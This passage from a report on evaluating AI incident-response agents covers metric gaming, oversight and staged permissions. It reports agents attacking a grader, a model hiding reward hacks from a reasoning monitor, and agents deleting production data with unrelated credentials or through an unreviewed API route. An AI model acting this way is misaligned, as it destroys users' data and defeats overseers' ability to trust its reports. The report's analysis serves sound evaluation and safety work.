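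| Closing a ticket early and reopening it | Time to closure | Share reopened, and time from first impact to final closure |
| Splitting one outage into several incidents | MTTR, longest incident | Total time that users were affected by each underlying fault |

Silencing alerts can lower the average outage time without improving the service. Suppose a service has 12 outages a month. In seven of them, most requests fail and engineers take 40 minutes to fix each one. In the other five, 2% of requests fail for three hours each time. The mean is about 98 minutes. If the assistant raises the alert threshold from 1% of requests failing to 5%, the five long outages are no longer recorded and the mean falls to 40 minutes, although just as many requests fail as before.

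Independent reports can reveal the missing outages. Google's Detectr system groups complaints from social media, support tickets and forums to find outages that the company's usual monitoring missed. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that it has been the first to escalate many outages. Evaluators can track the share of outages that users reported before any alert fired, and treat a rise after the assistant is introduced as a warning.

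**Restarting without repair** looks best on MTTR when the fault comes back often. If a program leaks memory and fails every six hours, an assistant that restarts it in three minutes each time has an MTTR of three minutes, while an engineer who spends 90 minutes fixing the leak has an MTTR of 90 minutes. But the restarts add up to 84 minutes of downtime every week, so the repair is better for users from the second week on.

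Early closure also lowers ordinary MTTR, as the 20-incident example showed. Counting reopened tickets reveals early closure only if the assistant reopens the old ticket, because a new ticket for the same fault doesn't count as a reopening. Someone other than the assistant therefore has to link tickets that share a cause.

**Splitting incidents** lowers MTTR by dividing the same downtime among more incidents. If a single fault breaks four services one after another for an hour each, recording one incident gives an MTTR of 240 minutes and recording four gives 60, although total downtime is 240 minutes either way. A team with a target for the number of incidents has the opposite incentive and may merge unrelated outages.

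Each of these actions is sometimes right. A badly set alert should be changed, a restart at three in the morning may be the best available mitigation, and two separate faults should be recorded as two incidents. So a poor result on a companion measure is a reason for an engineer to look at the cases. The assistant also must not be able to alter the companion measure, since agents in Incident-Arena's early tests even attacked the grading machine.

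### Training against written reasoning

Many evaluators now read or score an agent's trace, the record of its reasoning and tool calls. A trace grader, usually an LLM judge, can catch an agent that reaches the right answer recklessly. But if developers also train the agent on the grader's scores, it may learn to change its written reasoning without changing its behavior.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) contains evidence of this from a small training run that was not part of any production model. A penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, as Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, explain. The shortcuts were cases of reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score without doing the task properly. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

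- Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often hacking-related terms appeared in the reasoning, fell by 61%.
- Features of the solutions that go with reward hacking rose by 26%.
- The share of hacks that the model never mentioned in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Searching for those terms would have shown a large improvement while the hacking got worse. If the 26% increase reflects the number of hacks, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks the model didn't mention would then have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it acknowledged fell only from 89 to 80. The 61% would therefore mostly reflect a change in the model's wording.

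In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning hacking, but it does not show that the penalty caused the extra hacking, which can also grow in ordinary training.

The same could happen to an operations agent. If developers penalise it whenever its reasoning mentions restarting a service without knowing the cause, it can avoid the penalty by finding the cause or, more easily, by leaving out the admission. Developers should therefore base training rewards on the state of the system and the log of actions, and keep the trace grader out of training so that its scores remain useful as evidence. Google similarly avoids training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal, according to its report, as quoted by the blogger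 thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*.

The effect of weaker pressure is less clear. When AI Operator gets an incident wrong, an LLM judge criticises its reasoning and files a bug with a plan for improving the agent. Engineers can read that plan, and a bug report is much weaker pressure than thousands of automatic penalties. But if engineers keep choosing the version with the best trace scores, they may also select for reasoning that merely reads well. thezvi suspects that indirect pressure is one reason models' reasoning is becoming harder to monitor, though practices like Google's do not seem to have done much damage so far.

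An evaluator can watch for this by calculating an operations agent's silent share, the fraction of its violations that its reasoning leaves out. Fixed checks on the action log find the violations, and a reader or a judge counts the ones left out. If trace scores improve from one version to the next while the silent share rises, the higher scores probably reflect better writing rather than better actions.

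Written reasoning can mislead even without such a penalty. Conmy (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Some models answered yes to both and gave a coherent argument each time. The rate of such contradictions reached 13% in one production model but only 0.04% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 with extended reasoning, so the problem was rare in the best models of early 2025, at least on simple questions. Evaluators could test a diagnosis the same way by asking, in separate sessions, whether the release contributed more than the traffic and whether the traffic contributed more than the release.

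### Approval and oversight

Many companies rely on an engineer's approval to catch problems the scores miss. The approval rate is easy to report, but it does not show how well engineers catch those problems.

Two teams can each approve 96 of every 100 proposed actions but let through very different numbers of bad ones. If 95 of the first team's proposals are right and its engineers reject four of the five wrong ones, one bad action gets through. If only 80 of the second team's proposals are right and its engineers also reject four wrong ones, 16 bad actions get through. A rise in the approval rate is also ambiguous, because the assistant may have improved or the engineers may have stopped reading the proposals.

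A better measure is the catch rate, the share of wrong proposals that engineers reject. Evaluators can measure it by planting errors, as they can when testing a hallucination detector. Control software must block any planted proposal that an engineer approves, and the engineers should know that errors are planted from time to time. If they reject 14 of 20 planted errors, the catch rate is 70%, with a 95% interval of roughly 48% to 85%.

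In Bono's phishing trial, which included planted errors, analysts missed far more malicious emails after seeing the agent clear them. Sorting emails is quite different from diagnosing an outage, so repeating the experiment with on-call engineers and false root causes would be useful.

Engineers sometimes act on wrong advice. Press reports linked several outages of Amazon's shopping site to AI, but Amazon said AI tools had played a part in only one. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon does not consider AI the cause and attributes the wide impact to systems that let a user error spread too far.

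This mistake might not have shown up in a hallucination score. If the wiki was among the tool's permitted sources and supported the advice, the advice would have counted as supported, however old the page was. Schwartz and Waters (2026) point out in *Real-World AI Evaluation* that hallucination rates also do not show whether users notice an error or pass it on, and that a correct answer can take so long to check that it saves no time.

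#### The burden of review

The more an assistant produces, the less time a reviewer has for each item. Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect AI to multiply the volume of code by four to ten. An engineer who has two hours a day to review 20 changes can spend six minutes on each. With 80 changes, that falls to 90 seconds.

Google proposes that people review designs, intentions and policies instead of every line of code, while one agent writes the code and a strictly separate one defines the tests. This seems sensible for planned work, but it would not have prevented the PocketOS deletion, because the task was routine and the agent added the deletion on its own.

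#### Loss of skill

An engineer who rarely diagnoses faults may become worse at it, and so worse at spotting a wrong diagnosis. Papapanagiotou and colleagues think preserving manual skills artificially is counterproductive, and want engineers to focus on designing safeguards and evaluation data. But AI Operator still hands an incident to a person when it cannot find the cause or the incident falls outside its limits. If an assistant handles 90 of the 100 incidents an engineer used to handle each year, the engineer is left with the ten hardest and no longer gets practice on the easier ones.

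There is little direct evidence of how quickly on-call engineers lose their diagnostic skills. The loss will not appear in MTTR while the assistant is working, because the assistant does the diagnosing. A company can measure it by running regular drills in which engineers diagnose injected faults without the assistant, then comparing their speed and accuracy over time. Running the first drill before the assistant is introduced provides the baseline this comparison needs.

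### Three incidents and their scores

Agents with operational access have already caused outages and data loss. In the three cases here, the usual scores would have recorded surprisingly little.

The PocketOS case is the best documented, because both sides published accounts. According to Crane, the agent made the deletion with an access token it had found in a file unrelated to its staging task. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know it could also delete production data. When asked afterwards to explain, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked.

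Abdelwahab confirms the deletion and the overly broad token but disputes Crane's complaint that Railway's tokens could not be restricted. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process for creating a token made the broadest kind the easiest to get. Crane first restored the service from a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full. The permanent loss was therefore much smaller than it first appeared, though customers still had a weekend of missing bookings.

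A good test result covers only the routes that the evaluator tested. When Crane first reported the deletion, Railway's chief executive replied, "We have evals for this". Railway continuously tests its own agent, which has to present destructive operations for review. But the PocketOS agent bypassed those protections by calling an older part of the API directly.

Amazon is the only named source for what happened in the AWS outage of December 2025. Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* relays a *Financial Times* report in which anonymous employees say Kiro was working autonomously when it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon blames the misconfigured role and says the outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. According to GeekWire, the *Financial Times* attributed at least two AWS outages to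 Amazon's AI tools, but Amazon calls the claim of a second one entirely false.

Antipov (2026) reports a third case in *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"). In July 2026, an agent running Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups restored only part of the data.

The table shows what common versions of each score would probably have recorded.

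| Case | MTTR | Correctness | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Stops when the old backup is running, before the missing data returns | Unaffected, if the test covers only the staging task | None found by an existence check, because the volume was real |
| AWS Cost Explorer | About 13 hours, if the company counts the outage against the agent | A pass, if the test checks only that the recreated environment works | None found by an existence check, because the environment was real |
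| Production database confused with a test one | Stops when the database is running, even with data missing | Unaffected, if the test covers only the intended test database | Found only if the agent wrote down its assumption and somebody checked it |

Checking everything that changed, as UnderSpecBench and Incident-Arena do, would have flagged the deletion at PocketOS and the destroyed database in the third case. For the AWS outage, the result would depend on whether the agent had permission to recreate the environment.

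The PocketOS agent would probably have scored well for its explanation, since much of it matches the accounts of Crane and Railway. But the agent wrote the explanation, which Crane presents as a confession, after the event and in answer to a question. Conmy's results show that a plausible explanation may not describe how a model reached its decision, so the log of API calls is better evidence of what happened.

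The PocketOS agent was also not responding to an incident when it caused its outage, so an average over the incidents that an assistant handled would leave that outage out. Including it might not change the average much. Adding one 13-hour outage to 99 incidents of 30 minutes raises the mean from 30 minutes to 37.5. Companies should separately count the incidents that an assistant's action or advice helped cause, even if a person or an access rule was also at fault, and record the damage done in each. Otherwise the AWS outage would count as an access error and the shopping-site outage as a user error, and neither would be recorded as an assistant's failure.

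## Deciding which permissions the evidence supports

Suppose the online shop has to decide whether its assistant may roll back a checkout release at night without waking an engineer. The shop has scores for diagnoses, repairs, handovers and resolution times, some better than others. Combining them into one number could favour a dangerous assistant.

### Limits that a good score cannot offset

The table compares two invented assistants, each tested on 1,000 incidents. All scores are out of 100.

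| Measure | Weight | Assistant X | Assistant Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful repairs | 40% | 90 | 80 |
| Speed | 20% | 85 | 65 |
| Incidents handled without a human | 10% | 90 | 70 |
| Incidents without permanent data loss | 30% | 99.8 | 100 |
| Weighted total | | 91.9 | 82.0 |

X scores almost ten points higher than Y, although X permanently destroyed customer data in two incidents and Y never did. The two losses lowered X's score by only 0.06 points, because rare events barely change a percentage. Giving data loss more weight would not change the ranking unless that weight exceeded 98.6%.

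An assistant should therefore have to meet hard limits on forbidden actions and irreversible damage before anyone compares its other scores. Time, cost and coverage can be traded off against each other. For example, a company can reasonably accept slower repairs for a lower bill.

*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to AI advice for industrial plants. Its five checks cover matters such as whether the evidence is valid, whether the assistant has authority for the action, and what the action would do to the plant. An action that fails any check gets no total score, rather than a score of zero, and is left out of the ranking. The others get a weighted total, and the paper asks evaluators to show whether other plausible weights would change the order. Holding off, checking further and calling a human all count as valid actions.

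A strict limit could exclude an assistant that does less damage than the engineers it would relieve, since engineers delete databases too. The limit can therefore allow some repairable damage, at a rate based on the engineers' own record. For permanent loss, it is usually better to remove the permission that makes the loss possible. If X lost data only when it deleted storage volumes, the shop could take away that permission and test X again.

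### What zero observed harm proves

Suppose an assistant takes 300 actions and none does harm. If the true rate of harmful actions is $p$, the chance that $n$ independent actions are all clean is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the formula to surgeons for samples above 30, as a reminder that a procedure with no complications so far may still cause them.

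The true rate of harmful actions could therefore be as high as 1%, even though all 300 test actions were clean. At 3,000 actions a month, that would mean 30 harmful ones, though the real number may be far lower. To show that the rate is within a limit of one harmful action a year, a company would need about three years' worth of clean actions, or 108,000 at this volume. If one of the 300 actions had been harmful, the upper limit would have been about 1.6%.

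In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) use the exact formula to decide how long a clean record an agent needs before it is given autonomy. They calculate that ten clean approvals, a common threshold, cannot rule out a failure rate of 25.9%. Taneja and Weber work for Pheo, which makes a permission system for agents.

| Tolerated failure rate | Clean actions needed in a row | Expected approvals to get there |
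|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 202 |
| 5% | 59 | 392 |
| 2% | 149 | 965 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 3,807 |

The last column assumes that the agent fails at exactly the tolerated rate and that each failure resets the count to zero. A better agent needs fewer approvals. One that fails 0.5% of the time would reach 149 clean actions in a row after about 222 actions in total. But if failures reset the count, even an agent that fails too often will eventually get a long enough run by luck, so the 95% confidence no longer holds. It is safer to fix the number of actions in advance and count every failure among them.

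The bound also combines all kinds of harm. If 288 of the 300 actions were restarts and only 12 changed stored data, the upper limit on the risk of damaging data is 22%, because the restarts provide no evidence about that risk. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore recommends a separate record for each class of action.

Related failures weaken the bound further. If the 300 actions came from 20 incidents, and actions within an incident tend to succeed or fail together, the evidence may be worth only 20 independent cases, which raises the upper limit to 14%. An agent can also do a lot of harm at once by repeating the same mistake on every service in an afternoon. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) gives an example in which doubt about independence causes further clean runs to eventually lower confidence. The likely reason is that a very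 long clean run starts to look like one test repeated many times. The effect disappears for software simple enough to have no faults, but nobody could claim that of a language model.

Evidence also loses value when conditions change. In a numerical example for self-driving vehicles, *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) finds that 1,000 clean scenarios under the old conditions count for only as much as about 120 under the new ones, even though the new conditions contain fewer adverse situations. If the same ratio applied to an operations agent, its upper limit would rise from 0.3% to 2.5%. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues show in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* that attackers can manipulate telemetry to mislead such agents into harmful actions, so tests on unmanipulated data do not cover attacks.

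A count of zero harms also depends on how carefully evaluators looked for them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises asking how thoroughly a study searched for harm and how long it followed its patients. Follow-up time matters in IT operations too, because a rollback that removes a security patch can appear harmless until an attacker exploits the reopened flaw.

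If an engineer approves each action, a clean record partly reflects the engineer's review. Taneja and Weber know of no way to estimate from that record alone how often the assistant would fail unsupervised. An evaluator can get a closer estimate by scoring every proposal and counting the rejected ones as failures, but this still leaves out bad proposals that neither the engineer nor later checks caught.

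### Five stages of permission

An assistant can earn permission in stages, each of which exposes users to more risk than the last. In *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026) set out a similar order and argue that no claim about an assistant should go beyond the highest stage at which it has been tested. The table applies this to the shop's rollback permission.

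| Stage | Evidence needed to move on | Trigger for withdrawing permission |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of past incidents | Correct, supported diagnoses and suitable proposals on recent incidents; stops when evidence is missing | A new version does worse on the same incidents |
| Live test system | Rollbacks that work and hold, with no forbidden or out-of-scope action | A forbidden action, or a rollback that the team cannot reverse |
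| Silent running beside engineers | No harmful proposal in a preset number of live alerts | More unsupported proposals, or a loss of telemetry |
| Approved actions | Harmful proposals below the tolerated rate before review; engineers catch most planted errors | A harmful action gets through, or engineers catch fewer errors |
| Bounded autonomous actions | Harm stays below the tolerated rate as the number of actions grows | Any irreversible damage or out-of-scope action, or too many failed rollbacks |

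Replay takes few resources and uses real incidents, but the agent can't request data that nobody recorded or see what its actions would do. Collections of incidents also contain near-duplicates. Bilal and colleagues advise splitting them by date and checking for overlap, because otherwise an assistant may be tested on an outage nearly identical to one it has already seen. The live test system lets the agent take actions, including damaging ones, without harming production.

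In silent running, often called shadow mode, the agent receives live alerts and records what it would do, but it cannot change anything. The engineers should not see its answers until they have finished their own work on the incident, or the agent may influence the decisions it is compared with. This stage shows how the agent handles late data, false alarms and several incidents at once. It can't show whether a proposed action would have worked, unless the engineers took the same one.

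Once the agent can act with approval, each action needs a preview, a check of the result and a way to undo it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* discusses a proposal to give an agent more authority once people approve about 95% of its actions unchanged, but notes that no measurement supports that threshold.

Zhao and colleagues recommend that the first autonomous action be frequent, reversible and easy to test automatically. They take as their example Narya, a 2020 system that prevents interruptions to cloud machines. Narya chooses from a limited set of actions, and its developers tested it in nine production experiments.

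The number of autonomous actions should also start small. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which safe operation in one period supports a stronger prediction for the next. A simple version uses the 3/n bound. After 300 clean actions, an agent may take 100 more, because even at the upper limit of 1% the company would expect only one of them to do harm. If all 100 are clean, the total is 400 and the agent may take 133 more. It would need about 9,000 clean actions, which would take 12 such rounds, before it could take 3,000 in a month.

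A small company that rolls back two releases a month would need more than 12 years to collect 300 live rollbacks. It therefore has to rely mainly on the test system, a small blast radius and a reliable way to restore the newer release.

There is little published evidence for the upper stages. Of the 22 language-model systems that Zhao and colleagues audited, 14 only gave advice, six investigated with read-only access, and two could make changes. Neither of the two had a controlled comparison of outcomes in production.

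An assistant should lose permissions more easily than it gains them. Under the scheme in *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), promotion requires evidence and a recorded human decision, while demotion is automatic when quality falls. This makes sense because demoting an assistant too late could lead to data loss, which is worse than waking an engineer unnecessarily.

The number of failures that triggers action should allow for chance. If the shop tolerates a 1% rate of failed rollbacks, an agent with exactly that rate has a 26% chance of at least two failures in 100 rollbacks, but only a 2% chance of four or more. The shop could pause for a review after two failures and withdraw the permission after four. A single event that causes irreversible damage is enough to withdraw it.

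Some permissions should be withheld however good the assistant's record is. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) argues for a fixed ceiling that performance cannot raise. Taneja and Weber never allow unattended action in 13 of their 33 classes, including destructive commands and changes to access rights, because a clean record does not make an action recoverable. Their list also includes deployments, which could rule out the shop's unattended rollback. The shop might reasonably make an exception if it can restore the newer release within minutes.

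### How Google grants and withdraws permission

Google grants permissions to its agents in stages. Papapanagiotou and colleagues explain that agents start at L2, where an engineer approves every action. Agents advance to L3 only for specific, well-bounded scenarios, after sustained and "statistically significant" success on incidents whose correct answers experts have verified. Google also uses nightly tests to help decide whether to release a new version.

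Google's control program can automatically downgrade a request to L2 even after an agent has reached L3, so L3 does not guarantee permission for every action. Before each action, the program does a dry run, confirms that the action relates to an open incident, and checks for other changes in progress and anything abnormal in production. In a severe outage, engineers can also block new agent actions or revoke L3 everywhere at once.

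The design deals well with risks that change from hour to hour, but outsiders cannot tell how well it works. Google has published reductions in mitigation time only for L1 tools. For AI Operator, its agent that can act, it reports a run across "thousands of incidents". It has not published

- AI Operator's precision or recall,
- the success rate an agent needs for L3,
- the number of L3 actions and how many did harm, or
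- how often the control program downgrades a request.

The upper limit on the rate of harm depends on how many L3 actions AI Operator took. If it had taken 3,000 independent L3 actions without harm, the limit would be 0.1%. With 100, it would be 3%. "Statistically significant" is a weak requirement without a stated threshold. Given enough incidents, a success rate of 80% is significantly better than 70%, but the agent still fails one time in five.

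Malik (2026), in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, describes a similar system for Microsoft Azure's networks. Promotion depends on success rate, resolution time, unnecessary actions, rollbacks and how often people override the agent. If failures rise in one category of incident, the agent loses authority for that category, and if they rise generally, the whole system can return to only giving advice. Malik reports zero critical incidents, unneeded repairs in fewer than 5% of cases, and autonomous resolution of more than 90% of well-understood failures. Without the number of actions or the promotion thresholds, we again cannot calculate an upper limit on the rate of critical incidents.

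### What to retest after a change

A change to any part of the system can make earlier test results out of date. Zhao and colleagues warn that the tools can change even when the model's name stays the same. The table lists what to retest first.

| What changed | What to retest first |
|---|---|
| Model, instructions or memory | Every stage from replay up, starting with incidents the assistant once got wrong |
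| Tools or permissions | Scope, forbidden actions and recovery on the live test system |
| Telemetry | Diagnosis and stopping, with the new data and with parts of it missing |
| Infrastructure | Injected faults, rollbacks and the blast radius of each permitted action |
| Reviewers or approval process | The share of planted errors that engineers catch |

A new model can run silently while the old one keeps its permission. If the old one is no longer available, the new one should need approval for every action until it passes. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, would demote an agent automatically when a model upgrade pushes a measure past its threshold in repeated tests.

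A retest that finds no significant drop is weak evidence that nothing got worse. Suppose the old and new models diagnose the same 200 incidents. Only the old model is right on 12 of them, and only the new model is right on four. Accuracy has fallen by four percentage points, but the drop is not significant at the usual level (p is about 0.08). The company should decide before the retest how large a drop it would accept, and test enough incidents to rule out a bigger one. It should also read the 12 new errors, since one of them might have led to a harmful action.

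### A one-page scorecard

Each scorecard should cover one permission at one autonomy level, because a pass for rollbacks is no evidence about deletions. The company should fill in the decision rules before testing. Bilal and colleagues recommend reporting counts as well as rates, breaking results down by severity and model version, and stating who judged them. They also recommend listing the known ways to game each measure.

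The thresholds below are examples for the shop's rollback permission. The assistant has to meet the three hard limits before the other rows count.

| Measure | Unit | Denominator | Uncertainty | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hard limit:** forbidden actions | Attempts and executed actions, counted separately | All test runs and live actions | 95% upper limit (3/n if none) | Withdraw after one executed action; suspend after one attempt |
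| **Hard limit:** irreversible damage | Events, with a description of the loss | Actions that could cause it | 95% upper limit (3/n if none) | Withdraw after one event |
| **Hard limit:** reversible harm | Harmful actions | Actions of the same class | 95% upper limit, counting related actions together | Upper limit below 1% |
| Safe repairs | % that pass the outcome and safety checks | Runs on the live test system | 95% interval that allows for repeated tasks | Lower limit above the current procedure's rate |
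| Correct and supported diagnoses | % | Incidents in which the assistant chose to act | 95% interval | Lower limit above 90% |
| Unsupported claims | % | Claims in a random sample of reports | 95% interval | Upper limit below 5% |
| Stopping | % missed and % needless | Cases for stopping; cases for continuing | A 95% interval for each | Missed stops below 5%; needless stops within what the on-call team can handle |
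| Rollback decisions | Trigger recall and false-rollback rate | Harmful canaries; healthy canaries | A 95% interval for each | Recall above 80%; no more than one false rollback a month |
| Engineers' catch rate | % of planted errors rejected | Planted errors | 95% interval | If the lower limit is under 70%, do not count approval as a safeguard |
| Time to safe resolution | Restricted mean in minutes | All incidents assigned to the assistant | 95% interval for the difference from the control group | Trade-off: weigh against cost and coverage |
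| Engineers' work | Minutes, including review and rework | All incidents assigned to the assistant | 95% interval for the difference from the control group | Trade-off: weigh against the assistant's cost |
| Incidents the assistant helped cause | Number and damage | Live actions and months in service | 95% interval for the rate | Review each one; return to silent running after a severe one |
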